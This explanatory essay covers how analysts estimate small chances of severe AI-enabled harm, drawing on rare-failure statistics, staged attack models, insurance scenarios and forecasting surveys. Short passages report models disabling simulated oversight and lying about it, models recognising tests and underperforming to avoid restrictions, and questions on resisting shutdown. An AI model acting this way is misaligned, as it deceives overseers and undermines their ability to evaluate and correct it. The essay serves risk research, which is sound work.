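# Stating and acting on small chances of severe AI-enabled harm before the harm can be observed

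## What are these harms, and why can they not be observed in advance?

Severe AI-enabled harm is harm on the scale of mass casualties or very large economic loss that an artificial intelligence system helps to cause. The systems in question are general-purpose models, which learn patterns from large amounts of data and can then write text and code, answer scientific questions and, as "agents" connected to other software, carry out tasks with little supervision. Assessors mostly call such harms unlikely, but they would be extremely damaging. There is little or no direct evidence of them until they happen, so anyone who wants to prevent them has to act on an estimate. The threshold for "severe" is a convention. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) cites the one in California's SB 53, a law on the most capable models, which is over 50 people killed or seriously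 hurt, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

A person with no laboratory training who wants to spread a dangerous pathogen might ask a model for instructions. The model can explain a procedure and help when an experiment goes wrong. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology protocols. The would-be attacker still needs equipment, regulated materials and some laboratory skill. Uplift is the increase in this person's chance of success from using the model.

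An attack on infrastructure could follow a similar course. A criminal group or a state's intelligence service might use AI models to search the software behind a power grid for flaws, and then to write code that exploits them. In a severe case, a region would lose power for weeks. Bengio and colleagues report that criminal and state-associated groups already use general-purpose AI in their operations.

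In the remaining case, nobody intends the damage. A company gives an agent an ordinary task and broad access to its systems, and while doing the task the agent disables a control or destroys something people depend on. In laboratory tests, models instructed to reach a goal "at all costs" have switched off simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. The extreme version is loss of control, in which people have no clear way to stop the system. Based on evidence up to December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for that. In August 2026, the developer Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models (models that act against their developers' or users' intentions) from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

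Safety engineers call something that could cause harm a hazard. Here, the hazard is either a model that can coach an untrained attacker, or an agent with too much access. A precursor is an observable event that can lead to the harm, such as the theft of a model's weights, the trained numbers needed to run it.

### What "a 1% chance" refers to

An estimate of a 1% chance of an AI-assisted biological attack means little unless it specifies the period, the scope (one model, one company or the whole industry) and the conditions. If a disaster has a chance *p* of happening in each of *n* years or companies, independently, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The results below use this formula and simple multiplication.

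| What the 1% refers to | What it amounts to |
|---|---|
| The whole industry, over ten years | About 0.1% a year |
| The whole industry, each year | About 9.6% over ten years |
| One company, each year, with ten such companies | About 9.6% a year for the industry, if the companies' disasters are independent |
| The same, over ten years | About 63% for the industry |
| One year, on condition that a capable group makes an attempt, which itself has a 5% chance | 0.05% a year |

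The last two rows differ by a factor of more than a thousand, yet someone in a hurry could describe either as "a 1% risk". The industry's yearly chance of 9.6% also assumes that the ten companies' risks are independent. If one attacker with one method would succeed against all ten companies' models or against none, the chance is 1%. Models from different developers may well share weaknesses, so the true figure is probably between 1% and 9.6%.

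Older industries have settled on units for measuring risk. American aviation guidance uses failures per flight-hour, and British nuclear guidance uses deaths per plant-year (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*). AI models have no obvious equivalent unit, since a year of use can mean a thousand users or a billion.

"Chance" also has two meanings. It can mean a frequency, which is the share of many similar cases in which something happens, such as the share of patients who suffer liver damage from a drug. It can also mean a degree of belief, which is how strongly a person expects something given what that person knows. Someone who believes an event has a 1% chance should regard odds of 99 to 1 against it as fair. Only the second meaning applies to an event with no precedent. Two careful people can then give 0.1% and 5% for the same attack, with no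 count of past cases to show who is closer. Deep uncertainty is the term for situations in which people cannot agree on the probabilities, do not know them, or cannot even list the possible outcomes.

Expected harm is the probability of each outcome times its loss, added up over all outcomes. A 1% chance of a million deaths has an expected harm of 10,000 deaths, the same as 10,000 deaths for certain, although a government might reasonably treat the two very differently. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) applies to AI a version that insurers use for harm over time. In this version, catastrophes occur at random at some average rate and each causes a loss of random size, so the expected loss is the rate times the length of the period times the average loss per event. The calculation is easy, but the inputs are hard to estimate because nobody can give the distribution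 of losses without some idea of what could go wrong.

Anyone who uses such estimates to decide whether to act can raise a false alarm, by acting against a danger that does not exist, or miss a real danger by failing to act. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

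The risk that one developer adds to what others already pose, called its marginal risk, depends on what its rivals do. Absolute risk is the total that would follow if every developer behaved as this one does. Suppose five companies with equally capable models together create a 5% yearly chance of a severe attack. If one withdrew, the attacker would use another company's model, so each company's marginal risk is close to zero while the total stays at 5%. Anthropic gave this kind of collective action problem as its reason for rewriting its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities. The earlier version committed Anthropic to bringing its own models' absolute risk down to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Its Risk Reports now assess both marginal and absolute risk, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research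 centre GovAI. Ziosi and colleagues describe another weakness of marginal risk, which is that developers measure it against different baselines, including their own last model and their competitors' current ones. If the baseline rises with every release, each increase can look small while absolute risk keeps growing.

The word "threshold" has three meanings here. A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm that someone will accept. A capability threshold is a level of model ability that calls for added safeguards. AI developers mostly use it as a stand-in for a risk threshold because they can test ability. The stand-in is imperfect because the risk rises if more people start trying to build weapons, even if the model's ability has not changed. An escalation threshold is the point at which a finding must go to someone with more authority or trigger a stronger response.

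### Why waiting for data fails

With most products, people learn about danger from accidents and near-accidents, and regulators tighten the rules as cases accumulate. There are no comparable cases of severe AI-enabled harm to count. Carpenter and colleagues divide possible catastrophes into those that nobody has imagined, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that have already occurred. Drug regulators work mostly with known kinds of harm, such as liver damage. Doctors already know what it does to a patient, and trials and reporting systems provide enough cases for ordinary statistics. With AI, many of the harms that matter are still unseen or unimagined. American terrorism insurers face a milder form of this problem, and a federal programme has asked them to estimate their losses from a fictional radioactive car bomb in Atlanta. Even a clean safety record is weak evidence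 while AI models improve from month to month, because it comes from weaker models than the one about to go on sale.

Developers therefore test the model, usually with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of scored tasks. The score measures what the model can do, but whether a malicious novice would end up with a weapon also depends on materials, patience and the chance of getting caught. Researchers who tested this directly could break national security law or the Biological Weapons Convention, so they use harmless substitutes such as growing low-risk bacteria. Bengio and colleagues describe one uplift study in which models without safeguards gave substantial help on substitute tasks, compared with internet access alone. They also describe earlier studies that found small effects or none, but those had few participants and used models that are now out of date. Even a large, clear effect on a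 substitute task would not show how many people would try the real one.

Capability tests also become less informative as models improve. A benchmark is saturated when many models score near the top and it no longer separates stronger models from weaker ones. The best models already approach or exceed expert scores on a range of benchmarks for biological and chemical knowledge. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's best task-based tests of automated AI research have also saturated. A model that fails an easy test of dangerous knowledge probably cannot guide anyone through the hard parts, but a model that passes may or may not be able to, and the test has no harder questions to settle the matter. The developer then typically reports a "cannot rule out" finding, meaning it has not shown that a dangerous capability is present but cannot show that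 it is absent. Several developers released models with extra safeguards on that basis in 2025.

All such tests assume that the model behaves the same way when tested as it will in use. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell the two situations apart. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to judge which of 746 transcripts came from tests (413) and which came from real use (333). It scored them by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher "this is a test" rating than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model did best within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier could also separate test prompts from deployment prompts using the models'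 internal activity, with an AUROC above 0.7 for all six models.

Li and colleagues measured only whether models recognise a test, and a model that recognises one may not act differently. The evidence on behaviour is mixed. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that when reasoning models state that they are in a test, this has little effect on what they do. This is somewhat reassuring, but the finding does not cover models that recognise a test without mentioning it. The same paper mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) because the model appeared to recognise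 the evaluation. That caution seems justified, because a good result loses much of its value once the evaluator cannot rule out that the model was behaving well for the test.

After releasing a model, the developer sees conversations but seldom their consequences. Gomez and colleagues point to cases where a developer can observe a model helping with a weapon, or the theft of the model's weights, but cannot observe any resulting harm because it happens outside the developer's systems. If the developer has published the weights, anyone can run the model on private machines, and the developer may not even see the conversations. Public data do little to fill the gap because disclosure of how people use models is limited and mostly voluntary, as Ziosi and colleagues note, and so are reports to the main databases of AI incidents.

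Late information would matter less if the damage could be repaired. Gomez and colleagues divide reversibility into four questions: whether anyone can contain the event, regain control, restore the technical systems, and restore the condition of society. A contagious pathogen could be impossible to contain, and no developer can recall weights that others have already copied. An aviation authority can ground a fleet after one crash and protect most of the people who would have flown in it, but by the time an epidemic is first clearly observed, much of the loss may already be under way.

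### Who states these chances, and for what

Forecasters usually give numbers. Some are superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments. Forecasters need a question with a date and a clear test of what counts as a "yes" so that the answer can be scored later.

AI companies must decide whether to release a model, to whom, and with which safeguards. They often state the risk as a verbal probability, a chance given in words. In a pilot report on its Claude Opus 4 model, Anthropic put the risk that the model's own misaligned actions would contribute to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not completely negligible". Such a phrase can support a decision inside the company, where colleagues can ask what it is based on.

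Governments need a measure they can check against a limit and compare across companies. They also have a stake in the size of the loss, because the public will bear much of it if a disaster costs more than companies and insurers can pay. They depend heavily on developers for the facts, since developers hold the internal test results and share only some of them.

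## How can anyone estimate the chance of something that has never happened?

With no past cases to count, an analyst has to work from related evidence. Test results show how often a model fails on trial questions, and near-failures give some idea of the rarest failures still to come. A written scenario splits an attack into steps, some of which have happened before on their own. Any resulting estimate depends on an argument that could be wrong, but a simple correction can account for that possibility.

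### Counting clean trials

Suppose a developer puts *n* dangerous questions to a model and the model refuses every time. If each question has the same chance *p* of getting a harmful answer, and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A large *p* would make a clean run surprising. The developer can therefore ask how large *p* could be before a clean run became a 1-in-20 fluke, which means solving

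(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *np* is about 3 and *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99% confidence instead of 95%, the 3 becomes 4.6.

If a developer runs 3,000 trials and sees no harmful answer, the 95% upper confidence limit on *p*, the chance of a harmful answer in one trial, is about 1 in 1,000. Lowering that limit to 1 in a million takes about 3 million trials without a harmful answer. The true chance may be far below the limit, or zero. The 95% differs from the probability that *p* is below the limit, which is a degree of belief and also depends on what the developer believed before the test. A developer who began by treating every value of *p* as equally likely would get almost exactly the same limit, but there is no special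 reason to start with that assumption.

Even a 1 in a million chance of a harmful answer is a weak guarantee for a product that people query billions of times a day, because every billion queries would produce about a thousand harmful answers. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a chat model that wrongly complies with one prompt in a hundred million. A test set of a million prompts would miss the problem about 99% of the time, but ten billion prompts in real use would produce about a hundred failures.

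Many tests also ask each question only once or a few times. Models choose their words partly at random, so a question that gets a refusal a thousand times can still get a harmful answer on the next try. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five fairly small open models on 313 harmful questions. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully when it gave one answer to each and always chose the most likely next word. When 10,000 answers were sampled for each question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. An automated judge marked the answers, and some of the rise may come from its mistakes. A judge that wrongly flagged 1 answer in 10,000 would flag at least one for 63% of the questions. Olmo-3-7B's 17.9% suggests that the judge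 errs less often than that, at least on that model's answers.

More trials help little if they are unlike real use. Attackers change their wording when a model refuses, ordinary users find applications the developer did not foresee, and some models can distinguish a test from a real conversation. The trials may also not be independent. If a developer asks each of 100 questions 30 times, the developer learns a good deal about those 100 questions from the 3,000 trials. But for estimating the chance that a new question causes a failure, the effective number of trials is closer to 100, so the ceiling goes back up to about 3%.

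Small changes in wording can greatly change how often a model gives a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of their questions in 25 ordinary ways each, with no attempt at trickery. When one question asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the model Phi-4 answered harmfully about once in a million tries. It answered one of the rewrites harmfully 19% of the time. A developer who tested only the original wording could have run a million trials and seen almost no harmful answers.

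Researchers have found ways to measure rare failures with far fewer trials. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, which means deliberately making the failure common and then correcting for the change. They alter the model's internal activity to get an unsafe version, collect its harmful answers, and weight each one by how much less likely the original model was to give it. If 10% of the unsafe version's answers are harmful, and the original model is 1,000 times less likely to give each of them, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.001, or 1 in 10,000. They can estimate chances of about that size from 500 samples, while direct counting needs 10 to 20 times as many for the same accuracy. The method requires access to the model's weights, so an outside tester usually cannot use it on a commercial model.

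*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance of rare behaviour using only the model's answers. The method starts with a random set of prompts, keeps those that produce the worst behaviour, searches near them for worse ones, and repeats. If each round keeps a tenth of the prompts, four rounds reach behaviour with a chance of 1 in 10,000. Eshra and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for needlessly long answers, a costly but not catastrophic behaviour. Their prompts come from a mathematical rule for picking tokens (the word fragments that models read), and the estimated chances varied a lot with the rule. They therefore present the results as a way to compare models under controlled conditions and warn against reading them as rates in real use. OpenAI's "deployment simulation" uses realistic conversations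 but, as Eshra and colleagues note, loses precision when the behaviour is very rare.

### Extrapolating from the worst test results

Even when a test produces no harmful answers, some questions probably came closer to producing one than others. Researchers can use the closest questions to estimate how bad the worst one will be in a much larger set. Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, turned this idea into a forecasting method in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025).

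One forecasting method starts with each query's elicitation probability, *p*, the chance that the query produces the harmful behaviour on any one try. It converts *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), which spreads out the tiny values. It then takes the ten highest scores in the test set and plots each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher. Extreme value theory, the statistics of floods and other record events, gives reasons to expect these points to lie close to a straight line. Extending the line gives a forecast for queries rarer than any in the test set.

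In terms of the original probabilities, a straight line means that −log *p* shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the query at the edge of the worst 1% has a chance of 1 in a million, and the single worst has a chance of 1 in 10,000. Those are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, so the exponent has shrunk by a third. The forecast keeps shrinking it by a third. (Two invented points stand in here for the ten that the method uses.)

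| How rare the query is | Chance that it produces the behaviour |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 460 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 60 |

A developer who saw no failures in 1,000 queries would expect the worst of 100,000 queries to produce a harmful answer about once in 60 tries. An attacker who found that query could keep repeating it. The total risk can also be high when the risk from each query is low. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63%.

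Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. For two Claude models and their two base models, they used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict how bad the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries would be. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. Most of these large errors must have involved very small numbers, because the average gap between forecast and truth was under two percentage points. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

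Most of these tests measured the chance that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but leaves out every other way of giving the same help. A smaller check on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled repeated answers and searched them for a telltale keyword. The forecasts held up, with an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude. They also did well on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist shutdown, although the option a model chooses may have little to do with what an agent does when it has real access.

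The largest deployments in these experiments were about a thousand times the size of the test, but real ones can be millions of times larger. The method also assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same source, and later work has shown how important this assumption is. Schwarzer and Niekum applied the forecast to real user prompts marked as toxic, scoring each by the chance that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, they used 250 prompts to predict the worst of 2,050, an extrapolation of less than tenfold, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60. If a rare kind of prompt is much more dangerous than the rest and the test set contains none, the line describes only the ordinary prompts.

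Their remedy is to train the model so that its worst failures follow the line. This cut the squared forecast error by a factor of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings, and typically by a factor of about 3 on the toxic prompts. The approach is promising for failures that developers can score, but it can do little about a kind of input that is also missing from the training data.

Angell and colleagues report better results using their importance-sampling estimates in place of the fixed sentence, with reliable predictions of the worst cases among unseen queries. But their test was easy. They split 7,725 rewritten questions at random, so versions of nearly every question must have landed in both sets, and the unseen set was only a little over twice as large as the other. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) presents another estimator whose results could be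 used in the same forecast. Better inputs reduce the noise in the line, but the test set may still lack the right kinds of query.

Researchers also extrapolate from records of real harm. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) reviewed 67 estimates of the chance of civilisation-scale disasters in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*. Some of these took the death tolls of past biological attacks, assumed a power law (in which larger events become rarer at a steady rate), and estimated the chance of a much worse attack. Such estimates can disagree even when the record is long. One researcher compared two estimates for extreme solar storms and concluded that the chance was "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely". For AI-enabled attacks, there is no series of smaller disasters to extrapolate from.

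### Building an attack stage by stage

Forecasts of harmful answers leave out the steps an attacker must still complete after reading such an answer. To include those steps, analysts split the attack into stages, estimate the chance of passing each stage given that the attacker has passed the earlier ones, and multiply these chances.

Engineers use event trees and fault trees to calculate the chance of an accident that has never occurred. They work from the failure rates of parts such as pumps and valves, which fail often enough to count. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the technique to a 1975 study of American nuclear reactors. An event tree begins with something going wrong, such as a loss of coolant, and branches at each safety system according to whether it works. A fault tree begins with the disaster and works backwards through the combinations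 of failures that could cause it.

The table applies the same arithmetic to a biological attack, using invented figures. The AI model is assumed to help only with instructions and laboratory work.

| Stage | Chance without AI | Chance with AI |
|---|---|---|
| A group makes a serious attempt this year | 5% | 5% |
| It obtains workable instructions | 20% | 60% |
| It gets materials and equipment undetected | 20% | 20% |
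| It produces the agent | 10% | 20% |
| It releases the agent effectively | 25% | 25% |
| **All five** | **1 in 20,000** | **about 1 in 3,300** |

Uplift has multiplied the yearly chance by six, with a factor of three from the instructions and a factor of two from the laboratory work. The extra chance is 1 in 4,000 a year. If the model also encouraged twice as many groups to try, the total yearly chance would double again.

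Errors multiply as well. Suppose each of the five figures without AI could be wrong by a factor of three. If all five were wrong in the same direction, the answer would be off by a factor of 3⁵, or 243, so the true chance could be anywhere from about 1 in 80 to about 1 in 5 million. If the errors were independent, some would cancel, and a typical combined error would be a factor of about 12. But the estimates usually come from the same few experts with the same general outlook, so their errors are unlikely to cancel that much. Analysts can at least avoid false precision by giving each stage a range, drawing thousands of random combinations from the ranges, and reporting the spread of results.

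A less obvious mistake is to multiply the average pass rates of successive stages. Suppose a tenth of would-be attackers are skilled and pass each of two stages 80% of the time, while the rest pass each stage 2% of the time. The average pass rate at each stage is 9.8%, so multiplying the averages gives just under 1%. The right answer is 6.4%, almost seven times as high, because most of those who reach the second stage are skilled. Jackson and colleagues discuss Bayesian networks as a way to handle this dependence between stages. These are diagrams in which each event's probability depends on the events that lead to it, and analysts can update them as test results and incidents come in. But the more links a network has, the more probabilities experts must supply, and they find these hard to estimate.

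Careful people can reach very different estimates of the same risk. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the chance that laboratory research on enhanced influenza would start a pandemic. Both used the same clear, simple chain of events, in which a worker becomes infected and then biosecurity measures fail. The estimates still differed by a factor of more than ten million, entirely because of their inputs. The review also describes an estimate of the chance of nuclear war whose author openly selected his evidence so as not to seem alarmist.

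With AI, there is the added problem that nobody can list all the ways a general-purpose system might fail or contribute to an attack, and any path missing from the tree counts as having zero probability. Jackson and colleagues give this as the main reason classical methods fit AI poorly, and after a workshop with 22 experts they found no agreement on the best method. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI nevertheless calls for developers to use "state of the art" risk modelling, but does not define the term. I expect staged models to be more useful for comparing safeguards than for stating a total probability.

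### Pairing scenarios with insurance pricing

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter and colleagues propose a routine for filling in the missing paths. An agency writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, and a group of insurance underwriters estimates how likely the event is over a given period and how much it would cost. Meanwhile, the underwriters follow real incidents and revise their estimates for those incidents. The agency combines all the estimates, publishes them with the story, and starts another story. In one sample story, an AI system helps design a nerve agent used in an attack on the New York subway, and 5,000 people ride in contaminated cars.

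This approach helps by counting disasters that people would otherwise ignore. A scenario with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 and a loss of $100 billion has an expected cost of $100 million a year. An analyst who relies on history and has only a 25% chance of thinking of this scenario will, on average, allow for $25 million. The shortfall grows with each additional scenario of this kind. Carpenter and colleagues also want the storytellers and the underwriters to work independently, which should keep the author of a vivid story from setting its odds.

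They acknowledge that an imagined loss cannot be checked against reality. In their mathematics, they assume that the underwriters' errors are random and average zero, so the errors make the estimate noisier without pushing it up or down. This is a generous assumption. If most underwriters share a wrong idea about what AI models can do, asking more of them or running more rounds will repeat the mistake. People who have worked through many scenarios may also become overconfident that they have thought of everything.

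*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, August 2026) makes the practical case for the United States government to run such an exercise. The essay's model is the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, under which the government shares the cost of very large attacks with insurers. The Atlanta car bomb scenario came from the program's yearly "data call", which the Treasury has run since 2016 and has made compulsory for most insurers since 2017. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. In another modelled case, an attack on nuclear power plants, losses came to more than $240 billion.

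The programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year, and over 90% of the relevant insurers respond. According to the essay, terrorism looked uninsurable in the autumn of 2001 but now has a working insurance market. An AI version of the programme would give the government worked-out scenarios, loss estimates and people practised in making them, which would be useful even if the estimates were rough.

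But insurers in the terrorism exercise estimate only their losses, not probabilities, because they are told to assume that the bomb has gone off. Twenty years of terrorism insurance therefore support the half of *Dark Speculation* that deals with cost, but give little support to the half that deals with likelihood. The essay also argues that underwriting would calm exaggerated fears by giving less weight to implausible catastrophes. That could happen only if insurers in the AI version also estimated how likely each scenario was, since they can price the damage from an absurd event as easily as from a realistic one.

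Insurers don't seem to have private knowledge of the odds either. The Hindustan Times' *You can't trade your way through the AI apocalypse* reports that neither buyers nor sellers know how to price AI risks, and that an industry body has issued a template that excludes damage from generative AI from many claims. Some specialist cover exists, but the limits are small. The Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that Munich Re offers up to $50 million for errors by AI models, and that insurers often set the terms of such policies by running simulated tests of how often a model fails. An insurer's figure for a rare failure based on such tests has the same weaknesses as a developer's count of clean trials. Insurers are still worth asking about losses, because they have money at stake and long practice in estimating damage.

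### Allowing for a mistaken argument

Some calculations give extremely small probabilities. An analyst might conclude that a disaster has a chance of 1 in a billion, but that figure holds only if the reasoning behind it is sound. The analyst may have used the wrong theory, left out a path or made a slip in the arithmetic. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg proposed a way to take this into account. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

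P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

P(X|A), the figure the analyst reports, is the chance of disaster if the argument is sound, and P(X|not A) is the chance if it is flawed. Suppose the reported figure is 1 in a billion, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of disaster if it is flawed is also 1 in 1,000. The sound case contributes 0.999 × 0.000000001, or just under 1 in a billion, and the flawed case contributes 0.001 × 0.001, or 1 in a million. The total is about 1 in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed. Improving the calculation until it gave 1 in a trillion would barely change the total.

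Clean trials are of limited value for the same reason. Suppose a developer runs 3 million of them without a failure and, for simplicity, treats the ceiling of 1 in a million as the estimate. Suppose there is also a 5% chance that the tests left out a kind of question that attackers will use, in which case the chance of a harmful answer is 1 in 1,000. The overall chance of a harmful answer is then about 1 in 20,000. Running 30 million trials instead would barely change that. Reducing the 5% to 1%, perhaps by paying outsiders to find unfamiliar attacks, would lower the overall chance to about 1 in 90,000.

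The two new inputs are hard to choose. To estimate the chance of a flaw, analysts can look at how similar arguments have fared. The influenza estimates differ by a factor of ten million, so at least one of them must be wrong by a factor of more than 3,000. In that field, at least, 1 in 1,000 seems far too low for the chance that an estimate is badly mistaken.

P(X|not A) is harder to estimate. If an argument for safety is flawed, people are left with the estimate they had reason to hold before they heard it, because a flawed argument for safety is not evidence of danger. If that estimate was also 1 in a billion, the correction changes nothing. For a new technology with no record, reasonable people might start from very different estimates, and the formula cannot show which is right.

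The correction also applies to high estimates, though it usually changes them less. If an argument puts the chance of disaster at 10%, but there is a 30% chance that the argument is flawed and a 0.1% chance of disaster if it is, the corrected figure is about 7%. That is a reduction of less than a third, whereas in the earlier example a tiny doubt about the reasoning raised a very small estimate a thousandfold.

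## How far can forecasters' small probabilities be trusted?

To allow for the chance that an argument is flawed, an analyst needs an estimate that does not depend on it. For a harm with no precedent, that estimate usually comes from asking people who know the subject or who have forecast other things well. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and test forecasts, ran the most elaborate attempt, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), from June to October 2022. The institute's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part. The experts worked on AI, nuclear weapons, biology, climate or long-run risks in general.

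The organisers paid participants for accurate forecasts and for persuading others. They could not wait until 2100 to pay out, so for distant questions they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will answer. This works if careful thought brings everyone closer to the truth, but it also rewards forecasters for mistakes they all share.

The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Members of each group also disagreed widely. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay critical of such forecasts, notes that a quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave answers too close to zero to see on the published graph.

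Avital Morris reports, in a post written with the Institute, that participants disagreed about the risk of human extinction from AI nearly as much at the end as at the beginning. The organisers had expected debate to bring the groups together. Fatigue may have contributed, since 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out. The experts were also unusual in that about 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many people in that movement worry about AI. In a follow-up study, the Institute traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that had little to do with AI. If so, more months of debate about AI would probably not have reduced the disagreement.

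### Asking for "1 in X"

The Institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI was 2%. It later asked people from the same sample to answer in the form "a 1-in-X chance", after giving them ten events with known odds for reference. These included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million).

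| Who answered, and how | Extinction from any cause by 2100 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, in percentages | 1% | 0.38% |
| Experts, in percentages | 6% | 3% |
| Public, in percentages | 5% | 2% |
| Public, as "1 in X" | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

The public's median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000, when the question changed. In a world of eight billion people, that reduces the expected deaths from 160 million to about 270. The new question contained no information about AI that could justify the drop.

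It does not follow that 1 in 30 million is the better answer. The Institute changed the format and added reference events at the same time, and either could have moved people. Percentages invite answers between 1 and 99, so someone who means "possible, but extremely unlikely" may write 1%. Very rare reference events may pull answers the other way. A survey that used the "1 in X" format with only common reference events, such as rolling a five with a die, would help to separate the two effects. (Readers can misjudge "1 in X" too, which is a separate problem.)

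The follow-up did not include the tournament's participants, who had given their answers in percentages. A member of the Institute's staff expected a smaller effect on them, since superforecasters are used to small probabilities and many of the experts already had settled views. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect could matter. If the change of format lowered the superforecasters' estimate by a factor of only 100, their 0.38% would become about 1 in 26,000. Every published percentage for AI extinction therefore carries an unknown error from how the question was asked, which a narrow confidence interval around the median does not include.

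### Forecasts of an AI-enabled epidemic

A specific harm in a nearby year should be easier to think about. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic in 2028 with more than 100,000 deaths. "LLM" stands for large language model, the kind of AI that can explain a laboratory procedure. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same title gives the median expert's estimate as 0.3%, rising to 1.5% assuming that AI would match a top team of virologists on a test of how to troubleshoot experiments.

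The experts' median forecasts imply that safeguards could remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, the median was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if developers also kept their leading models' weights private and protected the models against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals), and if the law required sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. The nine-tenths figure may be more reliable than either forecast alone, because it would stay the same if the experts had overstated every small chance threefold. But nobody had tested the safeguards against a real attacker.

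Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. The Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched them by April 2025. Taken literally, the conditional forecast then implied a risk of about 1.5% a year.

A later panel's forecast was not that high. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. Their median for 2028 was again 0.3%, although their question was broader and also counted outbreaks that killed fewer than 100,000 people but caused $1 trillion in damage. The middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. These were different people, so no one necessarily contradicted their own earlier forecast. But forecasters may find it easier to predict a large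 increase in a hypothetical case than to raise their estimates that much when the condition comes true. The panel may also have decided that a written test is weak evidence of what a novice can do in a laboratory.

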